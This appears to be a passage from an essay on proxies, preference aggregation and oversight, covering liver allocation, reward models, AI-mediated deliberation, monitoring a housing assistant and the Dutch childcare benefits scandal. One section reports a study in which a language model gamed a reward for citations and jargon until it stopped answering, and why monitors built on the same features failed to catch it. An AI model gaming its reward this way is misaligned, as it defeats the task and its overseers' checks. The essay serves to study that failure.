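The older patient gets the liver because the score covers only five years and so counts just 0.8 of the younger patient's 24 extra years. Most recipients of any age survive that long, so being young adds little to a patient's estimated survival with a transplant. Younger patients also tend to survive longer without one, which lowers their score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. In 2024 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and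 colleagues argued that the five-year limit largely caused this.

There are serious arguments for the score. Before 2018, livers went first to transplant centres in the donor's region, so a patient's chances depended partly on where they lived. An evaluation by Allen and colleagues, published in 2024, found that after the change fewer people died on the waiting list and patients survived longer from the day they joined it. These are the results that matter to patients, although the evaluation compared periods before and after the new scheme, so other improvements in care may explain some of the difference. Predictions over 25 years would also be much less certain than predictions over five. And somebody who will probably die within two years has an urgent claim, while a younger patient may live to receive a later offer.

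That last argument fails for a young patient whose score is repeatedly too low to get a liver. Counting survival beyond five years would help that patient, but it would move livers away from older people who may die sooner without them. A more accurate five-year forecast can't settle which is better, because even a perfect one would leave out the later years that young patients could gain.

The United States had a similar argument about kidneys, but with the opposite complaints. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes concerns that the allocation system discriminated against older people and neglected differences in urgency. Several rounds of public consultation with patients, doctors and advocates produced a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

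### How training combines people who disagree

Ofqual and the transplant service chose their formulas deliberately, whereas developers of language models often don't choose a rule for combining people's preferences, because the training method already contains one.

The standard way to train a reward model on people's comparisons gives each answer a score u and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is:

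eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ ÷ (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾)

This works well when people broadly agree and make only occasional mistakes. But developers usually pool comparisons from many people without telling the model who made which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the scores then rank answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

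Suppose five tenants compare three ways of answering a question about a repair: a short reply with the date, a longer reply that explains the delay, and a leaflet. Three tenants like the short reply best, then the explanation, then the leaflet. The other two like the explanation best, then the leaflet, then the short reply.

| Reply | Preferred to short reply | Preferred to explanation | Preferred to leaflet | Average |
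|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Leaflet | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The explanation gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the short reply to either alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Borda count favours answers acceptable to many people over answers that some love and others hate. This can produce a good compromise or something bland.

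Their version of the proof starts with the scores that best fit the data. With those scores, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score. Real training has neither, so it only approximates a Borda count.

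Including the leaflet changes the outcome even though nobody prefers it to the explanation. Without it, the short reply wins by 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model may write many slightly different versions of the same answer, and these near-copies can change the scores in a similar way. The scores then depend partly on which answers the model happened to generate.

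People can also manipulate the result. If the three tenants who like the short reply falsely rank the explanation last, its average falls to 40% and the short reply wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people whose ratings train a model therefore have a reason to misreport what they want.

Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants annoys each of 80 richer students by 1 point and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 10 points. The net gain is 120 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grants out, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

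Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons between answers can't always reveal which one has the higher average benefit, because each comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. They add that ignoring how strongly people feel is sometimes an advantage, since it would be dangerous to let those with the most extreme preferences decide.

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted ranges did so for 13% when answers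 were compared by the low end of their range, and it was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. At the housing office, this method could flag a reply that most tenants like and a few find useless.

Developers can also choose a different voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many already replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before training. This amounts to ranking answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and would pick the short reply. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training methods that correspond to several other voting rules. None of these rules is right for every purpose, but a developer who knows which one is in use can at least defend the choice.

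### Limiting the harm to any one person

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose keeping each person's preferences separate and limiting how badly anyone can do. They assume that what people care about can be reduced to a list of features, and that each person gives each feature a fixed weight. They use "impact" to mean the overall effect of a model's behaviour on each feature. To find how much a person gains or loses, the developer multiplies the impact on each feature by the person's weight for it and adds up the results.

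This makes the problem much simpler, because total welfare and every individual limit are now sums of the same few quantities. The developer looks for the impact with the highest total that keeps each person n above a minimum, b:

welfare of person n ≥ bₙ

Suppose the housing assistant can favour short messages by an amount x and evening visits by an amount y, each between −1 and 1. Nine tenants each gain 2x + y. The tenth works evenings and gains x − 6y. The total for all ten is 19x + 3y.

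With no limit, the assistant sets both x and y to 1. The nine get 3 points each and the tenth loses 5, for a total of 22. If the office requires every score to be at least zero, x stays at 1 and y has to fall to 1/6. The nine then get about 2.17 points each, the tenth gets zero, and the total is 19.5. Protecting the tenth tenant lowers the total by 2.5 points, or about 11%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind always works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, the tenth tenant's preferences get one and a half times the weight of everyone else's. They also prove that each further tightening of the limit reduces total welfare by at least as much as an equal tightening before it.

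They tested the method on ratings of language-model answers by 2,387 people in five countries. When they maximised total welfare, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Ordinary pooled training also left some people worse off. With the limits in place, nobody fell below the chosen minimum, but average welfare dropped further as the limits became stricter. A small number of people accounted for most of this drop.

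These were calculations from estimated preferences, not reports from people who had used the resulting models. The guarantee covers only people in the data and only features on the list. The list here had 15 features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that is enough. In the housing office's case, the guarantee doesn't protect a tenant who never answers surveys, or one who mainly needs an interpreter if language isn't a listed feature.

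In this paper, zero is the welfare a person would get from a model that picks at random between two answers, which is a low standard for a public service. If two people want exactly opposite things, a minimum of zero gives both no more than a coin toss would. An office that wants nobody to be worse off than last year has to measure last year's service and use that as its minimum.

Someone must set the minimum, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who. They point out that pooled training already distributes harm and gives some people more influence than others, depending on who supplies the ratings. A written limit lets the people affected see that choice.

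### The Habermas Machine

People who disagree can also try to agree on something before anyone adds up their preferences. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind to help them do this. The team named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who holds that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under ideal conditions.

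In a typical session, five people in the UK privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and a separate reward model predicted how each person would rank the drafts from that person's opinion. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that, unlike a Borda count, isn't distorted by near-identical drafts. Participants then ranked the best drafts themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a set of revised statements.

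An earlier version of the system added up predicted levels of agreement instead. Its designers tried two rules, counting everyone equally and counting only the person who disagreed most, which are much the same as the housing office's highest total and maximin. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues point out that adding up assumes one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and that it rewards people who exaggerate.

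To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

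Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This did not happen when people only read one another's opinions, without a mediator. Groups seemed to converge about as much when the human mediator had written the better statement, so the quality of the summary may matter more than whether a machine wrote it.

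The researchers also measured how much of the minority's view went into each statement. They converted the texts into numbers and placed each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. A minority weight of 0 would mean that a statement matched the majority's opinions, and 1 that it matched the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

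That is good evidence that the machine did not simply write down what most people thought. But opinions still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Outside judges also found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in how well they represented the minority's view. Even when a statement represents the minority fairly, the decision that follows may still harm them.

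The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and again found that groups became less divided. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. These sessions left out the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly would normally hear.

Critics have objected mainly to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of discussion, which he did not think should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a statement can record a disagreement and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships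 in democratic discussion. The machine does little to support these relationships, since participants never talk to one another.

People may also decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the AI can represent every participant perfectly and still miss a large part of the public.

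The 2026 follow-up raises two further problems. The first is that the reward model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or whose views were rare in its training data, so the simulated election could get their votes wrong. Participants can catch these errors if the system shows them its prediction of their views and lets them correct it. The second is that in a large group, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with almost no content.

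For larger groups, the follow-up suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements from every ten tables, and finally merge the ten results into one. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it could easily lose the complaint of the housing office's 50 tenants. If they were spread out, they would be one person in ten at half of the tables, and each later stage could drop their complaint. If the office seated them together, they would fill five tables, and those tables' statements could include that their repairs now take weeks longer.

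## Noticing that the measure has stopped tracking the goal

The complaint of those 50 tenants could get lost in a large consultation, or in the office's own dashboard once the assistant is running. The average would be rising, so nobody would have a reason to look for them. The office therefore has to plan its monitoring before it switches the assistant on. It will need a record of the flats' condition beforehand and a group of tenants who still get the old service, and both are very hard to create later.

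### Measuring the goal separately

The office starts by measuring the goal independently of the assistant. Each month an inspector could visit a random sample of flats with a thermometer and a damp meter. Nobody may use the results to tune the assistant or set a bonus, because the inspections would then become another proxy.

This rule is easy to break by accident. If the office tries twelve versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the best inspection results, it has optimised slightly for inspection results, and part of the winner's good result is luck. The office should inspect a fresh sample of flats before it reports how well the winning version works.

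Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) points out that customers can rate only what they notice right away. A tenant knows at once whether the plumber was friendly, but she may not find out until winter whether he fixed the boiler. A survey is cheaper than an inspector and can cover the plumber's manners, but an inspector still has to check the boiler.

### Keeping some tenants on the old service

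If more flats are cold in January, the cause may be the assistant or the weather. The office can find out which by picking 200 tenants at random and having staff keep answering their messages as before. Since all tenants have the same weather, a higher share of cold flats among those using the assistant would suggest that the assistant is the cause.

Suppose inspectors visit 100 flats in each group and find the heating broken in nine of the assistant's flats and five of the others. This is only weak evidence that the assistant does worse, because if the true rate were 7% in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of at least four flats about one time in three. To get stronger evidence, the office can combine several months of inspections, or record something finer than working or broken, such as the number of days without heat.

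The two groups also share plumbers. If the assistant books the early appointments for its own tenants, the other group waits longer, which makes the assistant look better than it is. Reserving some plumbers for each group prevents this.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a much larger comparison of this kind, on social media. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another reduced the influence of extreme users, and a control feed showed the newest posts first. The researchers analysed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The feed that reduced extreme users' influence cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much. The researchers needed the surveys to find out what people thought of their feeds, because the post data only covered what they saw.

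### Plotting the score and the goal together

The office can now chart the assistant's score and the inspection results by month for both groups of tenants. A rising score is worrying if the flats stay the same or get colder.

Reducing the chart to the correlation between score and goal can cause false alarms, because the correlation can drop when nothing is wrong. In the earlier example, where the value of a reply and the error in its score each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, score and value have a correlation of 0.71 across all replies. Suppose the assistant sends only replies whose scores are in the top tenth. Among those, the correlation is just 0.38, although they are worth about 12 points more than the average reply. The score is as accurate as before, but with the low-scoring replies gone, the remaining scores are closer together, so errors account for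 more of the differences between them.

A correlation can also stay perfect while everybody's flat gets colder, as in these invented figures for three blocks:

| Block | Score last January | Temperature last January | Score this January | Temperature this January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 17°C | 70 | 14°C |
| B | 60 | 18°C | 80 | 15°C |
| C | 70 | 19°C | 90 | 16°C |

The correlation across the blocks is exactly 1 in both years. Block C still has the highest score and the warmest flats in the second year, but every block is three degrees colder. The office therefore has to check how warm the flats are as well as the correlation. It can also let the assistant send a randomly chosen draft in a small share of non-urgent cases, which keeps some low-scoring replies in the data and makes the correlation easier to estimate.

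### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used the logs of a training run that had gone wrong to calculate such a correlation for each stage. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The training score counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Nearly all of the fall came from responses that never reached a proper "Yes" or "No". The share that reached one dropped from 90% to 10.9%.

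Sahoo and Shenk mark each response +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it contains no answer, then correlate these marks with the training score over a moving window of 128 responses. A correlation near 1 would show that the score tracks correctness, but it was −0.020 at the end of training. With 128 responses, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.09 in either direction, so this result is effectively zero, and Sahoo and Shenk read it that way too.

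The measure would have been of limited use as an alarm. It hovered around zero during training, so there was no clear drop to show when things went wrong. This is unsurprising, because citation and jargon counts had little to do with correctness to begin with.

The average mark hid the damage too. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% were wrong, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about +0.03. The average would look nearly flat on a chart, although correct answers had fallen by 86%. A housing office could make the same mistake by scoring a mended boiler as +1, a botched repair as −1 and a case "awaiting information" as 0.

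Sahoo and Shenk also tried a measure that compares the gain in the training score with the gain in correctness. They put the two gains on the same scale by assuming that the score and correctness move together during the first tenth of training. But on a smaller test of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, so the baseline period included some of the damage. An office can avoid this by measuring its baseline before the assistant sends its first message.

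A third measure, meant to detect responses that merely look lawyerly, depended mostly on length. Training also rewarded length, so the measure rose almost to its maximum and stopped distinguishing good responses from bad. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitor must not rely on the same features as the score it monitors. An office has the same problem if it checks a tone score with different software that also reads tone.

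The experiment was one training run of one model. The researchers capped the length of responses while rewarding text longer than the cap allowed, so the model may have hit the cap before it reached its answer. Every question also came with an answer key, which a housing office doesn't have for most of its messages.

### Finding people who have left or gone quiet

An average over this month's messages leaves out the tenants who have given up writing. The office can instead track everyone who reported a fault in January, including those who later stopped writing or moved out. *Customer Satisfaction Incentives*, a theoretical paper on how firms should reward staff, similarly recommends measuring former and potential customers as well as current ones.

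Surveys can miss problems too. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2016) distinguish between whom a firm asks and who answers. Car makers, for example, often survey recent buyers, who may not yet know how the car holds up. Suppose the housing office surveys all 1,000 tenants, of whom 50 are badly off. Half of the other 950 reply, but only a tenth of the 50 do, perhaps because they have stopped expecting anything from the office. The office gets 475 replies from tenants who are fine and five from tenants who aren't, and concludes that about 1% of tenants are badly off when the true figure is 5%.

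Random visits avoid this problem if the inspector keeps going back until somebody opens the door. The office also has to visit enough flats. If 5% of tenants are badly harmed, the chance that a random sample of n tenants misses all of them is roughly:

0.95ⁿ

For 20 tenants that is 36%, and for 60 it is about 5%. Finding nobody in a sample of 60 doesn't mean that nobody is suffering, because if 2% of tenants were badly harmed, 60 visits would still miss them all about 30% of the time. The office would need about 260 visits to have a 95% chance of finding even one person from a group as small as the original ten tenants without heating, who are 1% of the total.

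The office can do much better by focusing its visits on tenants who are more likely to have been harmed. Suppose 100 tenants have gone quiet since the assistant arrived, and they include 40 of the 50 harmed tenants. Six random visits within that group would have only about a 5% chance of finding no harmed tenants, about the same as 60 random visits across the whole estate. The office has to report the two groups separately, or it will conclude that 40% of all its tenants are in trouble. It should also keep visiting some of the other tenants, because ten of the harmed tenants are still writing.

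### Deciding in advance what will stop the system

People who have announced a success find reasons to doubt bad news, as Goodhart saw with monetary targets. The office should therefore write down beforehand which result would lead it to switch off the assistant.

Suppose heating normally fails in about 2% of flats in a winter month. The office inspects 60 flats a month and decides that four or more failures will stop the assistant. The chance of that happening in a given month depends on the true failure rate:

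| True share of flats with broken heating | Chance that the rule stops the assistant |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 86% |

The rule catches a disaster quickly but a moderate problem slowly. At a true rate of 5%, there is a 27% chance that the assistant will still be running after three months. Lowering the limit to three failures would catch more problems but cause more false alarms. Even with the limit at four, a harmless assistant has about a one-in-three chance of setting off the rule at least once in twelve such months. The office should therefore respond to the first alarm by pausing the assistant and inspecting a larger sample, and it can switch the assistant back on if that sample looks normal.

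Some events should stop the assistant the first time they happen. If it closes a case about a gas leak, the office doesn't need to wait for three more such cases before stopping it.

The written rule should also name the person who will switch the assistant off, preferably somebody whose budget doesn't depend on it. Tenants will need another way to get repairs while it is off. Staff still answer messages from 200 of them, so the office knows that the old service works and can expand it.

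### Twitter's feed and what its users said they wanted

Outsiders can sometimes make this comparison without the institution's help. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that the ranking made tweets with no likes about 88% less visible. The ranking was a success by the engagement measure, since the company's own tests showed that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with one that put the newest tweets first.

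Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked whether Twitter's ranking was also a success by the users' own account. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, and about whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

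The newest-first feed is the comparison group. A comparison is needed because people choose whom to follow, so a feed full of angry tweets might only reflect a taste for angry accounts. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between the ranked tweets and the newest ones.

| As users judged it | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
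| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets only very slightly more, by 0.06. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would beat only about 52% of the newest ones. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than no ranking. Twitter would have missed this if it had looked only at time spent.

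Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking, so the feed people had asked for was more comfortable but not necessarily fairer. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not tilt further towards the user's own side.

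Stated wishes can mislead in other ways. People may say what they think sounds respectable, or be too bored by the twentieth tweet to think about their rating. In this study, about half of the available tweets came from Twitter's own ranking, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been too rare for anyone to choose. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured immediate reactions. Other researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other side.

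The audit shows that what a person clicks on can differ from what they want on the same day. A housing office that asks tenants what they want should compare their answers with its inspection results, and investigate when the two disagree instead of assuming that the survey is right.

### Why managers overlook the gap

A manager may have all of these readings on one screen and still think that everything is fine. People often answer an easy question, such as "Is the score above 80?", in place of a hard one, such as "Are the homes in good repair?", without noticing. This swap helps to explain surrogation, in which people treat a measure as if it were the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term in *Lost in Translation* and ran two experiments on managers whose pay depended on measures of a company's strategy. Surrogation was most common when pay depended on a single measure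 and less common when it depended on several.

Removing the bonus doesn't solve the problem. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that a measure was enough to cause it even with no pay attached. Its results also support the idea that keeping measure and strategy apart takes more mental effort. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found in brain scans that people process phrases about measures more like concrete words, and phrases about strategy more like abstract ones. A dashboard that shows the harmony score in large figures and mentions warm homes in its title can therefore lead people to treat the score as the goal, even if nobody's salary depends on it.

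The American bank Wells Fargo is the usual warning. It wanted long-term customer relationships and measured them by cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Employees ended up opening accounts that customers had not asked for. An article in the NZ Herald recommends paying people on several metrics, because this reminds them that no single metric captures the strategy.

Several other remedies have some experimental support:

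- Choi, Hecht and Tayler's follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found less surrogation among managers who had selected the strategy themselves. Merely taking part in discussions about it did not have the same effect.
- Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that letting people explain their decisions in writing reduced surrogation.
- *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested measurement systems that managers could adapt. As UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* explains, the flexibility prompts managers to ask whether the current measures still represent the strategy.

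These experiments were about business strategy, so they don't prove the remedies would work on a housing director. But the remedies would take little effort to try. The office could ask each manager to write a paragraph every month about the coldest flat the inspector found.

### When people adopt the score as their own aim

Surrogation is a mistake about what a number represents, but value capture goes further and changes what people are trying to achieve. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes it in three steps. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simpler, usually numerical version. That version then dominates their reasoning in that part of life, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances.

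Nguyen's opening example is a couple who went on holiday in Europe with an old friend and skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits. He guesses that they followed the step count because it was clearer than anything competing with it, not because they had decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

His main case is *U.S. News & World Report*'s ranking of American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that students used to compare schools with different missions, which pushed them to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most students seemed to assume that they should aim for the highest-ranked school. Some had a practical reason, since employers look at rankings too, but Espeland and Sauder thought that most cared about the rank itself. Part of their evidence comes from online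 discussions, where people preoccupied with rankings may post more than others, so it is better evidence that capture happens than of how common it is.

Value capture undermines the Twitter audit's method. Milli and colleagues could find a gap because users still had opinions about tweets that differed from their clicks. Suppose the housing office's app shows each tenant a civility rating with a green badge, and some tenants come to care about the badge. When a survey asks whether they get on well with the office, they think of the badge and say yes. Their answers now match the score, so comparing the two would show no problem even if the flats were at 14 degrees.

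Capture is particularly hard to detect when people keep their old vocabulary, a case Nguyen calls application capture. An academic may sincerely say she values truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by how often others cite it. A repairs manager could likewise say he cares about warm homes, but read out the score when asked how the homes are. Asking him which flats are cold this week, and how he knows, would reveal more than asking about his values.

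The office therefore needs measurements that don't depend on anyone's opinion of how things are going, such as readings from the inspector's thermometer. A record of what tenants wanted, and why, from before the score existed also helps. New tenants and new staff can offer a fresh view, but perhaps not for long. Nguyen notes that people who haven't yet worked out their own values may adopt the ready-made ones as a shortcut.

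Nguyen doesn't object to using proxies. Someone who wants to feel healthier can chase a step count for a few months, then ask whether they do feel better, and drop the count if they don't. They are still pursuing the richer aim because they keep checking the number against it. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the extra motivation. Nguyen regards value capture as a trade-off and thinks people see its benefits more clearly than its drawbacks.

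A measure's benefits come from what makes it portable, meaning that people who share little background can all understand it. Drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, Nguyen compares two old English measures of land. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. That made it good for sharing out land fairly, but only local people could say how big a hide was. An acre is the same size whatever the soil, so an official who has never visited can use it. A large institution needs measures more like the acre because it has to compare and add up reports from many places.

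For some goals this loss of detail is worth accepting. Nguyen's examples are cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, where huge numbers of people have to work towards the same target. He sees much less to gain from a shared standard for fitness, music or family life. He suggests a kind of federalism, with some values set on a large scale, some by small communities and some by each person.

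A regulator that oversees 40 landlords can't read every tenant's reasons, so it needs a measure such as the number of days without heating, counted the same way everywhere. The tenants in one block may care just as much that the caretaker knows who is in hospital and waters their plants. The office can report the days without heating to the regulator without asking the caretaker to put a number on this kind of care.

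## Letting people contest the score, and changing the measure

Some tenants will know that the assistant has failed them long before an inspector visits. Suppose the assistant closes a tenant's case because it has no photograph of her boiler. She tried to upload one, but the form rejected the file.

To put this right, she first needs the office to tell her that it has closed the case, that software made the decision and how she can challenge it. She also needs a reason specific enough to answer, such as "We have no photograph" rather than "Your request did not meet our criteria". Then the person who reviews her case must be free to depart from the score. The software did follow its own rule, so a reviewer who may only check for that will turn her down.

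The office also needs a way to use her case to correct the measure. If nine tenants win appeals in a month because of the upload form, somebody should search the records for every case that the assistant closed because a photograph was missing. If there are 140, the office can fix the form and reopen all of them, including the 131 whose tenants never appealed. Without this step, each successful appeal gets only one boiler fixed, and the other closed cases still count as successes.

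### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands all four parts were missing, weak or late. The Dutch tax office pays parents an advance towards childcare and later works out what each family was entitled to. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, it falsely accused 26,000 families of fraud between 2005 and 2019. Many lost their homes and jobs.

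From 2013 a self-learning model helped to choose whom to investigate by giving applications a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model used applicants' nationality as an indicator, and called this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the staff received no explanation of the scores, so they couldn't tell whether a high score came from a missing invoice or a foreign passport. Parents could also be investigated without being flagged by the model, because officials who suspected a childminding agency investigated the parents who used it.

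Much of the damage came from a recovery rule that had nothing to do with AI. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the costs, the office could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €14,000 a year, the benefit covers €12,000 and the parent pays the other €2,000, but she can prove only €1,700 of it. A proportional rule would still pay benefit on the €13,700 of costs that she can account for:

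€12,000 × 13,700 ÷ 14,000 ≈ €11,743

She would owe €257. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owed €12,000, about 47 times as much, for the same €300 gap in her receipts.

Such debts then grew. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the office reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, part of it rightly. The office also deducted her debts from her rent and health care allowances. In 2017 it began taking money from her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month from a gross monthly salary of about €3,718.

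An appeal offered little protection. The Joop opinion article *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* calls objecting practically pointless. Even a sympathetic reviewer could do little, because the Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the office could reclaim in proportion.

Whether parents had notice is less clear than most accounts suggest. For years the government assumed that the office had stopped benefits without warning. But Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* describes a case in which a court accepted that the office had repeatedly written to one mother between 2007 and 2009 to ask for proof. By then the family had received more than €690,000 in compensation, and its lawyer expects to appeal. Even so, a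 letter asking for documents doesn't explain why the office picked somebody out.

Warnings from inside the tax office did not change the rule either. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser there, wrote a memo advising the office to compensate a group of parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The report criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax office. The government resigned the following month.

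### Compensation six years later

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). By February 2026 all the recognised victims had received a full assessment, though about 7,400 were contesting theirs. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), published a month later, reports that about 19,000 parents had claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and that the state had paid 3,300 of them.

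The government wants every parent entitled to this extra money to have an offer by the end of 2027. A foundation that interviews parents in person handles much of the work. In September 2026 it was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In the remaining 15 months, it would complete about 10,000 claims at the higher rate and 4,500 at the lower one. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is expected to miss its target.

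Claims per month is also a proxy. The government's digital route takes 45 days, compared with 180 at the foundation, yet IamExpat reports that roughly 80% of parents chose the foundation. If the foundation reaches 675 claims a month by cutting interviews short, parents will lose the full interviews that presumably led many of them to choose it.

The number of victims is in dispute too. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people close to the assessments said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, at most about 23,000 of the 43,000 recognised parents were victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this as well, and the real victims waited longer as a result.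 The ministry is not asking for the money back.

Some of those harmed never received a benefit themselves. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state was liable to the three children of the mother whose wages it had taken. The children had each received between €6,000 and €8,000 under a fixed scheme. The court treated the family as exceptional, so other children can't rely on the ruling automatically. The following week, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

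### How well people review a score

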